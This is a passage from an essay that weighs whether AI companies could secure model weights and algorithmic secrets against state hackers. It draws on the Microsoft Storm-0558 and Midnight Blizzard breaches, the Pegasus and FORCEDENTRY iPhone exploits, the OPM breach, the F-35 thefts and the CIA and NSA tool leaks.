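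Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a disloyal insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

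Storm-0558 had already got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes that the hackers had taken over the engineer's device before the purchase, and that it failed to notice this when it gave the engineer a login to its own network. A lab that hires quickly or buys smaller companies could admit an intruder in the same way.

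### How the State Department noticed

A State Department analyst found the intrusion on June 16, 2023, through an alert that the department's security team had built and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The team had recorded which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes, and the alert flagged departures from that pattern. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

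The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later, and could not look back at what the hackers had done because nobody had kept the log.

The State Department caught the hackers about a month after their first known access, while the SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for nine months. The hackers may have had access earlier, since Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. State warned Microsoft, whereas in the SolarWinds case a company had warned the government. State did not need a government's powers to catch the hackers, because any customer could have bought the log and written the alert, although the Board thought that smaller organizations would struggle to analyze so much data.

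After Microsoft revoked the key, it could treat every use of the key as an attack, which helped it trace the victims. Notifying them was harder, because some dismissed the warnings as spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's warning email looked fraudulent, and he learned that hackers had been in his account only when the FBI told him a month later.

### The Review Board's verdict

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors and, behind them, a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority.

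Microsoft's most striking error was leaving the stolen key valid for so long. Regularly replacing signing keys limits how long a stolen one is useful. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 the manual process led to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The 2016 key, which it had planned to retire that March, still worked two years later, and Microsoft had no automatic alerts to notify the responsible teams of its age.

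Microsoft also did not check whether it had issued the tokens it accepted. The Board thought a system that looked for details found only in genuine tokens would probably have stopped or exposed the forgeries. Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine when or how the key left its systems.

The Board compared these practices with those of the other large American cloud providers:

- Google recorded tokens in a database when it issued them, as far as possible, so that it could recognize a token it had never issued. It also replaced keys automatically where it could.
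- Amazon Web Services derived narrow signing keys from each user's credentials and had every request signed separately. A signature on one request could not authorize a different one.
- Oracle required each customer to have its own keys, so one stolen key could not open every customer's account.

Each protection that the Board recommended would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, and at least one major provider already used it. After almost any break-in, investigators can name something that would have stopped it, but this finding is stronger than ordinary hindsight because Microsoft's competitors had already put such measures in place.

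The other providers redesigned their login systems after Aurora with this kind of attacker in mind. Google's Threat Analysis Group has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. Microsoft had the same warning from Aurora in 2009, and another in 2011, when hackers stole secrets behind SecurID, a widely used system of login codes.

The comparison is limited because the Board learned about the other providers' systems largely from the providers themselves, and it compared their designs rather than their results under the same attack. Some of the measures also might not have worked. Nobody knows how the 2016 key got out, so the hackers might have been able to steal a newer one in the same way.

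### What Microsoft changed

By July 3, 2023, Microsoft had revoked the key, fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts, and replaced its other signing keys using systems it considered safer. It also improved its monitoring and later stopped reserving the most detailed logs for customers who paid extra.

In November Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a broader program of security reforms. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to go further and publish a timetable for reforms across all the company's products. It also suggested that managers consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved. One Board member was Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit who had described the phases of an intrusion in 2016. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft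 to improve its foundations. His opinion is well informed, but he could observe Microsoft's effort more easily than its ability to resist a state.

### A test account without a second login step

In January 2024, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had got into its corporate email. The hackers worked for the SVR, the intelligence service behind the SolarWinds operation.

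They got in by password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on a large number of accounts. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that one password worked on an old account in a test environment. The password was enough because the account had no second login step. Microsoft adds that the group is skilled at abusing the permissions users give to applications, which can let an intruder move from one cloud system to another.

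A guessed password for a test account should have given the hackers far less access than they got. They reached highly sensitive corporate mail, and in March 2024 Microsoft reported that they had also got into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

The theft of executives' emails is poor evidence that AI labs will need the government's help, though Aschenbrenner cited it as such. The attackers began with a password spray, which an amateur can try. Moving from the test account to the executives' mail took more skill, but Microsoft could have made the first step much harder on its own by requiring a second proof of identity. That is ordinary good practice, and Google had made security keys mandatory for its staff seven years earlier.

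The Secure Future Initiative was only a few months old when Microsoft disclosed the break-in, too new to be judged fairly by it. The break-in is a better test of what Microsoft had learned from the previous summer, and the Board took it as a sign that the company had still not made security enough of a priority.

### Preventable and unavoidable breaches

Two of the three break-ins were preventable, meaning that the victims could have stopped them with measures that were known and practical at the time. The exception was Hafnium's entry into customers' Exchange servers in January and February 2021. It was close to unavoidable for customers who needed to run such a server on the internet, though they could still have limited what the hackers reached from there.

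Preventable breaches like these are good evidence that today's AI labs could not keep out a state's hackers. Microsoft has far more money and security staff than a young AI company, and it sells security products. It still left a key in use for years too long and forgot to protect a test account. A fast-growing lab has probably made similar mistakes, and a state's hackers would need to find only some of them.

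These breaches are much weaker evidence that no company could resist alone. D(Microsoft) was low because of errors that Microsoft could have corrected, so the break-ins do not show how high a company could raise D. Companies were also already using the protections the Board recommended, so those protections required no secret government knowledge.

A pessimist can reply that a company has to prevent every breach, and that each one being preventable does not mean that all of them are. RAND counted 38 kinds of attack on model weights. Suppose a very careful company has a 95 percent chance of closing off each kind, independently of the others. Its chance of closing off all 38 is

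0.95^38 ≈ 14 percent.

With a 99 percent chance for each, it rises to about 68 percent. So even a company that makes few mistakes is likely to leave attackers a way in.

But Storm-0558 needed several failures at once, whereas this calculation assumes that any one gap is enough to let an attacker in. Someone had to lose the key, Microsoft had to leave it valid, and the mail service had to accept it for the wrong accounts without checking where the tokens came from. As in the earlier four-step example, an intruder who must beat several independent protections will probably fail on any one attempt, so layers of defense can make up for many individual mistakes.

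The same neglect had weakened several of Microsoft's protections, so their failures were not independent. The Board acknowledged that any one failing might have been understandable, but objected to the pattern. Adding layers of protection therefore helps an AI lab less if one overworked team maintains them all, or if managers can waive them all to meet a deadline.

Commercial pressure may also keep companies from taking security measures they are able to take. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after doing so interrupted service to customers, and a lab racing to release a model will face similar choices. This fits Ladish's argument that competition would keep companies from paying for the best security, an obstacle that regulation could reduce.

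The state's persistence is harder to deal with than the mishandled key. Handling the key better would have prevented the break-in the Board investigated, but Storm-0558 would still have wanted the mail. When Microsoft revoked the stolen key, the group began phishing almost immediately to get back into the same mailboxes.

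## Pegasus and phone hacking without a click

In 2021, Pegasus spyware infected iPhones without any action from their owners, even when the phones had the latest software. By contrast, hackers got into Microsoft's email systems in 2023 and 2024 with the help of mistakes that the company could have avoided. In 2022, Ladish and Heim relied on Pegasus more than on any other state attack, and DasSarma chose the same example when 80,000 Hours interviewed her.

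### What NSO sells

NSO Group, the Israeli company behind Pegasus, sells governments a ready-made hacking service. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish explained that a customer enters a target's phone number and gets access to everything on the phone. Pegasus can read messages and browsing history and record sound and video. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, called the business "access-as-a-service" because it serves states that cannot build such tools themselves.

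Beer and Groß list a *New York Times* journalist, human rights defenders in Morocco and Bahrain, and Amnesty International staff among the targets of NSO's tools, which the company says are for fighting terrorism and crime. According to a lawsuit described by Smalley (2026) in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*, Pegasus was also used at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 on staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. The attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations.

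In 2016, NSO's customers had to text their targets a link and get them to click it. By 2019 they could infect a phone without a click through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature, and they used it against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) describes a second zero-click attack in 2020, through Apple's messaging service, iMessage. Apple responded with BlastDoor, which handles incoming messages in a sealed-off part of the phone. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO built its next attack, which they named FORCEDENTRY, to get around BlastDoor.

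### A computer built inside an image

FORCEDENTRY arrived as a message with what looked like a GIF, the format of short looping animations. Apple wanted GIFs to loop forever, so iMessage processed each one outside BlastDoor before showing it. The software ignored the file's name and worked out the format from the contents, so a file labeled as a GIF could be in any of more than 20 formats. NSO used a PDF that contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for scanned documents.

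JBIG2 saves space by storing one picture of a letter and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears on the page. It can also store the differences between the reused picture and the original, then combine those differences with the reused picture pixel by pixel. Each pixel is black or white, stored as 1 or 0, so combining two pixels is a logical operation such as XOR, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

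Apple's software for reading JBIG2 images had a flaw in how it counted the symbols an image needed. A specially made file could push the count past its maximum, so that it started again from a small number, like an odometer rolling over. The phone then set aside too little memory, and data spilled into the memory next to it. The image's drawing commands could then read and change memory unrelated to the image.

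NSO still needed a way to do calculations, such as finding things in memory, and JBIG2 has no programming language. But its logical operations were enough. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR with 1 turns any bit into its opposite, so

(a AND b) XOR 1 = NOT (a AND b).

This combination is called NAND, and circuits built only from NAND gates can carry out any computation. NSO arranged more than 70,000 drawing commands into a small computer that could add and compare numbers, and ran the next stage of the attack on it. Beer and Groß considered FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated attacks they had seen.

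Marczak and colleagues work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. They found Pegasus on a Saudi activist's phone in March 2021, but did not recognize the files that had delivered it until they re-examined a backup months later. They sent the files to Apple on September 7, and Apple released a fix six days later. The researchers believe FORCEDENTRY had been in use since at least February, so it worked for about seven months.

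### A floor for stronger states

A company built FORCEDENTRY, although DasSarma blamed a state for it. This makes the example more worrying for an AI lab, because governments without great hacking talent of their own could buy an attack that, in Beer and Groß's judgment, rivaled what people had thought only a handful of states could do. A top-tier state can presumably do at least as well, so FORCEDENTRY is a rough lower bound on its abilities.

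Ladish and Heim cited a cost of millions of dollars for an attack like this, which could fit within RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation. A state might therefore attack the phones of a lab's staff even if the lab were not its priority.

Once a state has a working attack, each extra phone costs little. NSO's customers targeted an average of about 100 phones a day in the WhatsApp campaign. The main cost of using a zero-day widely is the risk of losing it. Suppose each infected phone has a 1 percent chance of reaching an investigator who recognizes the attack. After 1,400 phones, discovery is practically certain. After ten phones, the chance is only

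1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10 percent.

A state that used a zero-day on ten researchers at one lab could therefore expect it to stay undiscovered much longer than those used by NSO's customers. Marczak and colleagues write that NSO's tools keep being discovered because it sells to governments that use them recklessly. If so, the known cases come disproportionately from careless users, and more careful intelligence services may have phone attacks that nobody has detected.

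The tools can also spread beyond their first buyers. Calif, a security research team, mentions two recently leaked iPhone hacking kits, Coruna and Darksword. A leak lets more people attack phones, but it also lets Apple study the tools and fix the flaws they exploit.

### Lockdown Mode

In December 2021, Beer and Groß called a zero-click attack "a weapon against which there is no defense", short of not using a device. Seven months later, Apple announced Lockdown Mode, an optional defense that switches off features hackers had used to get in and is meant for the "very few" users worried about spyware (Fortune, 2022).

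A phone in Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachments, does not show link previews, and refuses FaceTime calls from anyone the owner has not called in the past 30 days. It also turns off some web technologies, so some sites do not work properly. Because the phone no longer opens most of what strangers send it, Apple could add this protection without finding every flaw in its image software.

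Fixing individual flaws did not keep NSO out of iPhones. Citizen Lab later found another NSO zero-click attack on the phone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society group. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* reported that the attack worked on what was then the latest iPhone software. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) found that it, too, exploited a flaw in an unusual way of compressing images, so NSO had again got in through much the same part of the phone.

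By March 2026, Apple knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) adds that Citizen Lab has documented two attacks that the mode blocked, one with Pegasus and one with Predator, a rival product.

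This record is impressive for a setting that anyone can turn on for free, especially since the people most likely to use it are those spyware customers most want to hack. But Apple and Amnesty can count only the attacks they discover, and they were talking about commercial spyware, not the private tools of a top-tier state.

MacRumors also reports that some spyware stops its attack when it detects Lockdown Mode. A spyware company that wants to protect an expensive product has good reason to move on to an easier phone, but a state that wants one particular researcher's secrets has less reason to do so. Lockdown Mode might therefore be less effective against a priority operation than it has been so far.

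In November 2026, Calif released a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, the first public demonstration of its kind. The phone's user had to accept a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices (Adorno, *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, 2026). The attack was therefore not zero-click, and it would be harder to carry out from another country. It survived a software update, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026). Calif had published no technical details by November 8 (*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell how much of the attack depended on the user's help.

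Pegasus remains strong evidence that an ordinary, well-maintained phone cannot keep out a capable state, but it is weak evidence that no company can build one that would. Within a year of FORCEDENTRY, Apple greatly improved its phones' chances of resisting such attacks, mostly by giving up convenience.

### Tagged memory

In 2025, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defense that is on by default in new iPhones. It targets the kind of bug that FORCEDENTRY exploited, in which data spills from one block of memory into another. The chip tags blocks of memory, and a program must present the matching tag to use a block. If data spills into a block with a different tag, the chip stops the program.

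Calif writes that Apple spent five years and "probably billions of dollars" on this protection. Apple's own research found that the protection disrupted every publicly known chain of flaws for attacking modern iPhones, including the two leaked kits. But known attacks are an easier test than an attacker who has studied the defense. In May 2026, Calif announced an attack that worked on a Mac with the protection turned on. The team had found the flaws in late April and used AI to help build the attack. That October, iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had also bypassed the protection on iPhones, and that Apple had responded with an update.

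These were researchers' demonstrations, and much of the hacking that investigators catch is less ambitious. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* describes a campaign that attacked phones through websites their owners were likely to visit, using only flaws that updates had already fixed. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* describes a more serious case, in which someone may have used a flaw in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on chosen individuals whose phones ran versions older than iOS 26. Making employees update their phones promptly would therefore stop some attacks on a lab, but FORCEDENTRY shows that it would not stop them all.

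More secure phones have not ended the demand for spyware. In August 2026, Apple warned users in 110 countries that spyware attacks might have targeted them (Leong, 2026, *Apple Sounds Mercenary Spyware Alarm For Millions Of iPhone Users*). In November, it sent more warnings to users in 99 countries (deCourville, 2026, *Apple Sent Out iPhone Spyware Alerts In 99 Countries*). Apple sends these warnings when it detects signs of an attempt, which may have failed.

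### Taking the spyware maker to court

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019. NSO argued that it shared its government customers' immunity from American lawsuits, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, as Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* explains. WhatsApp won the case in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025.

In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) puts the final judgment at $4,447,190, or about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 phones. NSO's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

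WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026, saying that NSO was still targeting its users. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an investigator at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because that would help spyware makers hide. In October, Judge Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not proved its case. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

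WhatsApp described the new attacks as spearphishing, meaning deceptive messages aimed at particular people. If WhatsApp was right that NSO sent them, NSO was trying to trick users in 2026, whereas in 2019 it could infect their phones through a call. Zero-click attacks on WhatsApp may have become harder, or NSO may have found that tricking users was cheaper.

An AI lab attacked by a foreign intelligence service could expect even less help from the courts. NSO is a company with assets and a reputation to lose, and the courts rejected its claim to sovereign immunity. An intelligence service has a much stronger claim to that immunity and little reason to obey an American judge.

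### From a researcher's phone to a lab's secrets

Model weights are not on researchers' phones. Leading models now take up terabytes, and people work on them through servers. DasSarma's 2022 example, a model of "a couple of gigabytes", would have fit on a phone.

A phone does have a microphone, and it goes to meetings. An hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits per second, takes up

16,000 × 3,600 / 8 ≈ 7 million bytes,

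or 7 megabytes, about the size of a couple of photographs. The phone can send the recording over the mobile network, so a limit on what leaves the lab's own network makes no difference. If two researchers explain a new training method to each other beside an infected phone, the attacker has the algorithmic secret without ever breaking into the lab.

DasSarma's two defenses against FORCEDENTRY are giving phones no access to anything important and having no phones. A phone that cannot open work email or documents cannot leak them, but it can still record conversations unless it is kept out of the room. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* reported that experts at the time advised people at risk to take the milder step of turning off iMessage and FaceTime. This would have blocked FORCEDENTRY, but not an attack through another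 app.

After hacking the phone, an attacker who wanted the weights would still have to log in as its owner, get from that account to the servers that hold the weights, obtain permission to copy them or find a way around the controls, and send out terabytes without anyone noticing.

A hacked phone helps an attacker most with logging in. Many companies send a code to an employee's phone as the second login step, and spyware can read that code and may find the password too. Physical security keys avoid this problem because no code is sent to the phone. A lab that also checks which computer is being used, as Google does, would reject a correct login from an unknown machine.

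In the earlier four-step example, an attacker with an even chance at each step succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If a perfect phone attack guarantees the first step, the chance doubles to (1/2)^3, or 12.5 percent, but the attacker still usually fails. Pegasus is therefore much stronger evidence that today's labs would fail to protect algorithmic secrets than that they would fail to protect weights.

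This calculation probably understates how useful a hacked phone is, because the information on it can also help with the later steps. Months of messages could show which colleagues have access to the weights, how the lab approves requests to copy them, and who is in debt or angry with the company. An intelligence service could use that to recruit an insider, who already has some of the access an outsider would have to gain.

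The defenses are cheap compared with the rest of a lab's security. Restricting every employee's phone might be impractical, but a lab could start with the dozens of people who Aschenbrenner guesses need to know the details of a breakthrough. It could give them work phones in Lockdown Mode, issue security keys, and have them leave all phones outside when they discuss unpublished methods. It would be much harder to stop them from talking about work near their own phones at home or over dinner.

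## Thefts from the US government and its contractors

Ladish and Aschenbrenner both cite the theft of the US government's security-clearance records, which would help an intelligence service find people to recruit. Hackers took them in 2014 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, and American officials suspected China (CNN, 2015). Hackers working with the Chinese military stole plans for the F-35 fighter, and the CIA and NSA lost some of their own hacking tools. The owners had strong reasons to protect these secrets, but in the cases with a detailed public record, their defenses were much weaker than those reasons would suggest.

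### The security-clearance records

OPM's inspectors had been reporting serious weaknesses since fiscal year 2007. Esser (2015), in *OPM*, gave Congress the results of their 2014 audit. Of the agency's 47 major systems, 11 were running without a valid authorization, the formal check that a system meets security standards. Two of those belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The inspectors advised OPM's director to consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorization, but the agency kept them all running. The agency also had no accurate list of its servers and databases. Most of its workstations required a smart card to access the network, but none of its major applications required one.

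Krebs on Security (2016) recounts the break-in at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) from a House committee's report. In March 2014, the government's computer emergency team told OPM that someone was taking data from its network. OPM watched the intruder for about two months, then removed him on May 27. But a second intruder had already logged in on May 7 with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks, and installed a backdoor. The second intruder took background investigation files that summer and 4.2 million personnel records in December, then began taking fingerprints in March 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intruder only in April 2015. The thefts exposed background information on 21.5 million people.

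The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored their inspectors. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes the report as blaming "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". The committee's Republican majority was judging a Democratic administration, but the inspectors had already documented many of the same failings.

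The committee also said that requiring a second login step for remote access, as OPM did in early 2015, would have shut the intruder out. This probably would have blocked the login with KeyPoint's credentials, but it might not have removed an intruder who already had a backdoor, since the hackers were stealing fingerprints as late as March 26, 2015.

OPM was slow to recover from the breach. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization, about twice as many as the year before. Esser had told Congress that OPM put authorizations on hold while it modernized its network.

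OPM had left valuable data very poorly defended for years, so the theft is poor evidence that a state can beat strong defenses. Labs have newer systems than OPM did and usually know which servers they own. They should worry more about the attackers' use of a contractor's login.

### Ladish's account of the CIA officers

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that the OPM theft exposed CIA officers even though the CIA kept its records in a different database. CIA officers often pose as State Department diplomats, and a diplomat with no file at OPM would stand out. According to Ladish, the United States had to pull officers from diplomatic posts around the world.

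Reporting from 2015 supports a narrower claim. A *Washington Post* story, reprinted by HeraldNet as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, says that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, and mentions no other embassy. Officials told the newspaper that China could have compared the records with a list of embassy staff, but did not say that it had.

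Some evidence suggests wider damage. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that around 2013 American intelligence noticed Chinese spies rapidly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into Africa and Europe. Officials thought that China had combined several stolen datasets, including government personnel records, but they had no proof. The identifications began before the second intruder took the background files in 2014, so those files can't explain the first ones. An earlier theft might, since a former official told the magazine that American intelligence had learned of an initial OPM hack in 2012.

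Knake argued in *The OPM Hack* that the CIA could limit the harm because it knew about the theft. He added that if an OPM database really was enough to unmask CIA officers, the agency should have dealt with the problem long before.

### The F-35 and the skill to build it

The F-35 thefts look more like what AI labs fear, because the thieves wanted technical secrets from private companies. The best public evidence comes from the prosecution of Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman who worked with two Chinese military officers from 2008 to 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*, one officer broke into American companies and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su told him which ones to steal, translated some of them, and helped write reports for Chinese military intelligence on their value.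 A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), the thieves took the F-35 Flight Test Plan, which skilled employees had spent nearly 60,000 hours preparing. It set out how many aircraft the program would use for testing, how engineers would test each component, and with what instruments. The thieves also took a training presentation on the missile launcher of the F-22, an older stealth fighter, and claimed to have 85,000 files on the C-17 cargo plane.

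Ladish said that the hackers got to the F-35 plans through less secure contractors. That is plausible, but the prosecutors noted that nobody could trace every file to the company that lost it, because so many companies worked on the same projects. This is a warning for AI labs, which also share sensitive work with suppliers, because a lab that can't tell where a file leaked will struggle to stop the next leak.

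The hackers needed Su's expertise as well as their own. He went through one 1,467-page list of files and marked 146 files and folders to steal. A thief inside an AI lab's document system would have a similar problem, since somebody would have to recognize the few methods that matter among years of failed experiments, but stealing model weights would require much less sorting.

Ladish showed his audience a picture of the F-35 next to a "copycat fighter", which he said China had built using much of the stolen material. The charges against Su concerned hacking and illegal export, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone used the files in an aircraft. In emails that AIN (2016) quotes, Su boasted that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels", but this is weak evidence because he hoped to sell what he stole. AIN also reports that people credit his data with helping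 China develop the Y-20, a cargo plane similar to the C-17.

Su emailed his translation of the test plan in May 2012, too late to influence the original design of the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, whose prototype flew in 2011. Earlier thefts could have influenced it. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, who said that spying had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be".

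But even with stolen plans, China had to work out a great deal for itself. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China still struggled to match American fighters, although it had stolen American designs, hired Western engineers and obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft.

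Engines were the hardest part. The J-20 first used Russian engines and then a Chinese substitute. In 2023, about twelve years after the prototype flew, the engine China wanted for it was still in flight tests. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli explain that approximate copies are not enough because even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A factory that has the blueprint for a part still has to learn to make it reliably.

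Matt McInnis, a China specialist quoted by The Aviationist, thought that Russian help and espionage together had cut China's lag from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. The stolen designs could have helped a lot, as Anderson and McInnis believed, and still not have been enough, as Gilli and Gilli argued.

Algorithmic secrets are the closest equivalent of these designs at an AI lab, since the thief still has to build something with them. But a team that already trains large models may be able to test a new method within weeks, while nobody can build and test a jet engine that quickly. Stolen weights are more like a finished aircraft that the thief can duplicate without learning to build the engine. China's trouble with the J-20 is therefore some reason to expect that thieves would struggle to use stolen methods, but very little reason to expect this with stolen weights.

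The fighter thefts are also a better precedent than SolarWinds for moving large amounts of data. Gilli and Gilli, as quoted by The Aviationist, write that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to some 50 terabytes, including designs of stealth fighters. That is 25 times the size of a two-terabyte model, although access to data is not proof that the hackers copied it all. At one megabit per second, sending it out would take

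400 trillion bits / 1 million bits per second = 400 million seconds,

or nearly 13 years. If the hackers did copy most of it, nobody was enforcing a limit like that.

### The CIA's and NSA's own tools

In 2016 an insider took a large collection of hacking tools from the CIA unit that builds them, even though an intelligence agency should be a much harder target than a personnel office. WikiLeaks began publishing material from the collection in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA discovered the theft only from the publication, a year after it happened, and had to shut down some operations, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak.

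The CIA's own review blamed the Vault 7 leak on "woefully lax" security. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that employees shared administrator passwords and could use thumb drives without restriction, and that the unit had not divided its network to keep people away from tools they didn't need. The review also said that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies. According to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*, the unit had prioritized building cyber weapons over protecting its own systems.

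Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* adds that the CIA could not tell how much the insider had taken, because it did not monitor users on the network that held much of the material. Estimates start at 180 gigabytes and go up to 32 terabytes in that article and 34 terabytes in The Hill's. The lowest estimate is less than a tenth the size of a two-terabyte model, and the highest is 17 times its size. The insider may therefore have taken far more data than a thief would need to take from a lab. Limits on internet traffic would not prevent this kind of theft, because an insider can carry the data out on a disk.

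In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools online. In May 2017, an attack that the United States blamed on North Korea used one of them to lock computers around the world. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. An insider may have supplied them, or hackers may have found them on a machine that the NSA had used in an operation. Investigators arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home huge amounts of classified material, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

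Wiblin remarked to DasSarma on 80,000 Hours that nobody was known to have penetrated the NSA. That could still be right if he meant outsiders breaking into its classified networks. But an AI lab would care whether its secrets got out, and the NSA's secrets did get out. Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, also leaked a large number of its documents in 2013.

The CIA suffered a worse loss, in this case to a foreign state. Foreign Policy reports that from 2010 to about 2012 Chinese intelligence exploited a flaw in the online system the CIA used to communicate with its agents in China, and imprisoned or killed dozens of people. Knake wrote that the CIA protects nothing more closely than its sources and methods. This would be the strongest of these cases for the premise that states can get at well-guarded secrets if the system had not been badly designed. In 2022 Citizen Lab reported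 that the CIA's websites for the system had such serious flaws that researchers could start from one and find hundreds of others. The agency also had to put the system online so its agents could reach it, much as a lab has to keep a model online to serve customers.

### What this means for government help

Situational Awareness concedes that the government "does not have a perfect track record" on security, but argues that only the government has the powers and expertise to protect secrets of this importance. It can, for instance, vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. The CIA had those powers in 2016, but they did not stop the Vault 7 theft. The unit the files were stolen from lacked individual passwords, controls on thumb drives and a record of who copied what. A company can provide all of these without a government.

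Government help therefore would not guarantee a lab's security. A lab might benefit greatly from NSA staff who test its defenses and warn it about attacks in progress, but very little from officials who check its paperwork. Vetting the lab's staff would also create a new risk, because the government would have to collect information about their debts, foreign contacts and personal troubles, and hackers have already stolen one such set of records.

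Supporters of government help can reply that the public hears mostly about failures, because successful secrecy doesn't make the news. Governments have also kept some large secrets for decades. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War, and the public learned little about it until 1974. An organization that can keep a secret that large for that long should be able to protect a few files.

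However, a secret can stay out of the newspapers and still reach a rival state. Bletchley kept its secret from Germany, but John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Some insiders at AI labs have already stolen from their employers.

Weights go out of date quickly, though, so a government could still be very useful to a lab if it kept most secrets safe for a year or two, even if it eventually lost some.

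## Known intrusions and thefts at AI companies

The essays compared AI labs with phone owners, fighter-jet makers and a uranium plant because few thefts from AI companies were public at the time. Prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets in March 2024. A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public in July 2024, a month after Situational Awareness was published. Two more cases, at Anthropic and OpenAI, followed in October 2026. Nobody has shown that a state carried out any of these four cases.

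They still say something about states, and they need no analogy to do it. In the terms of the earlier inequalities, a top-tier state can bring more effort than an intruder who has already got in:

A(state) ≥ A(intruder) ≥ D(asset)

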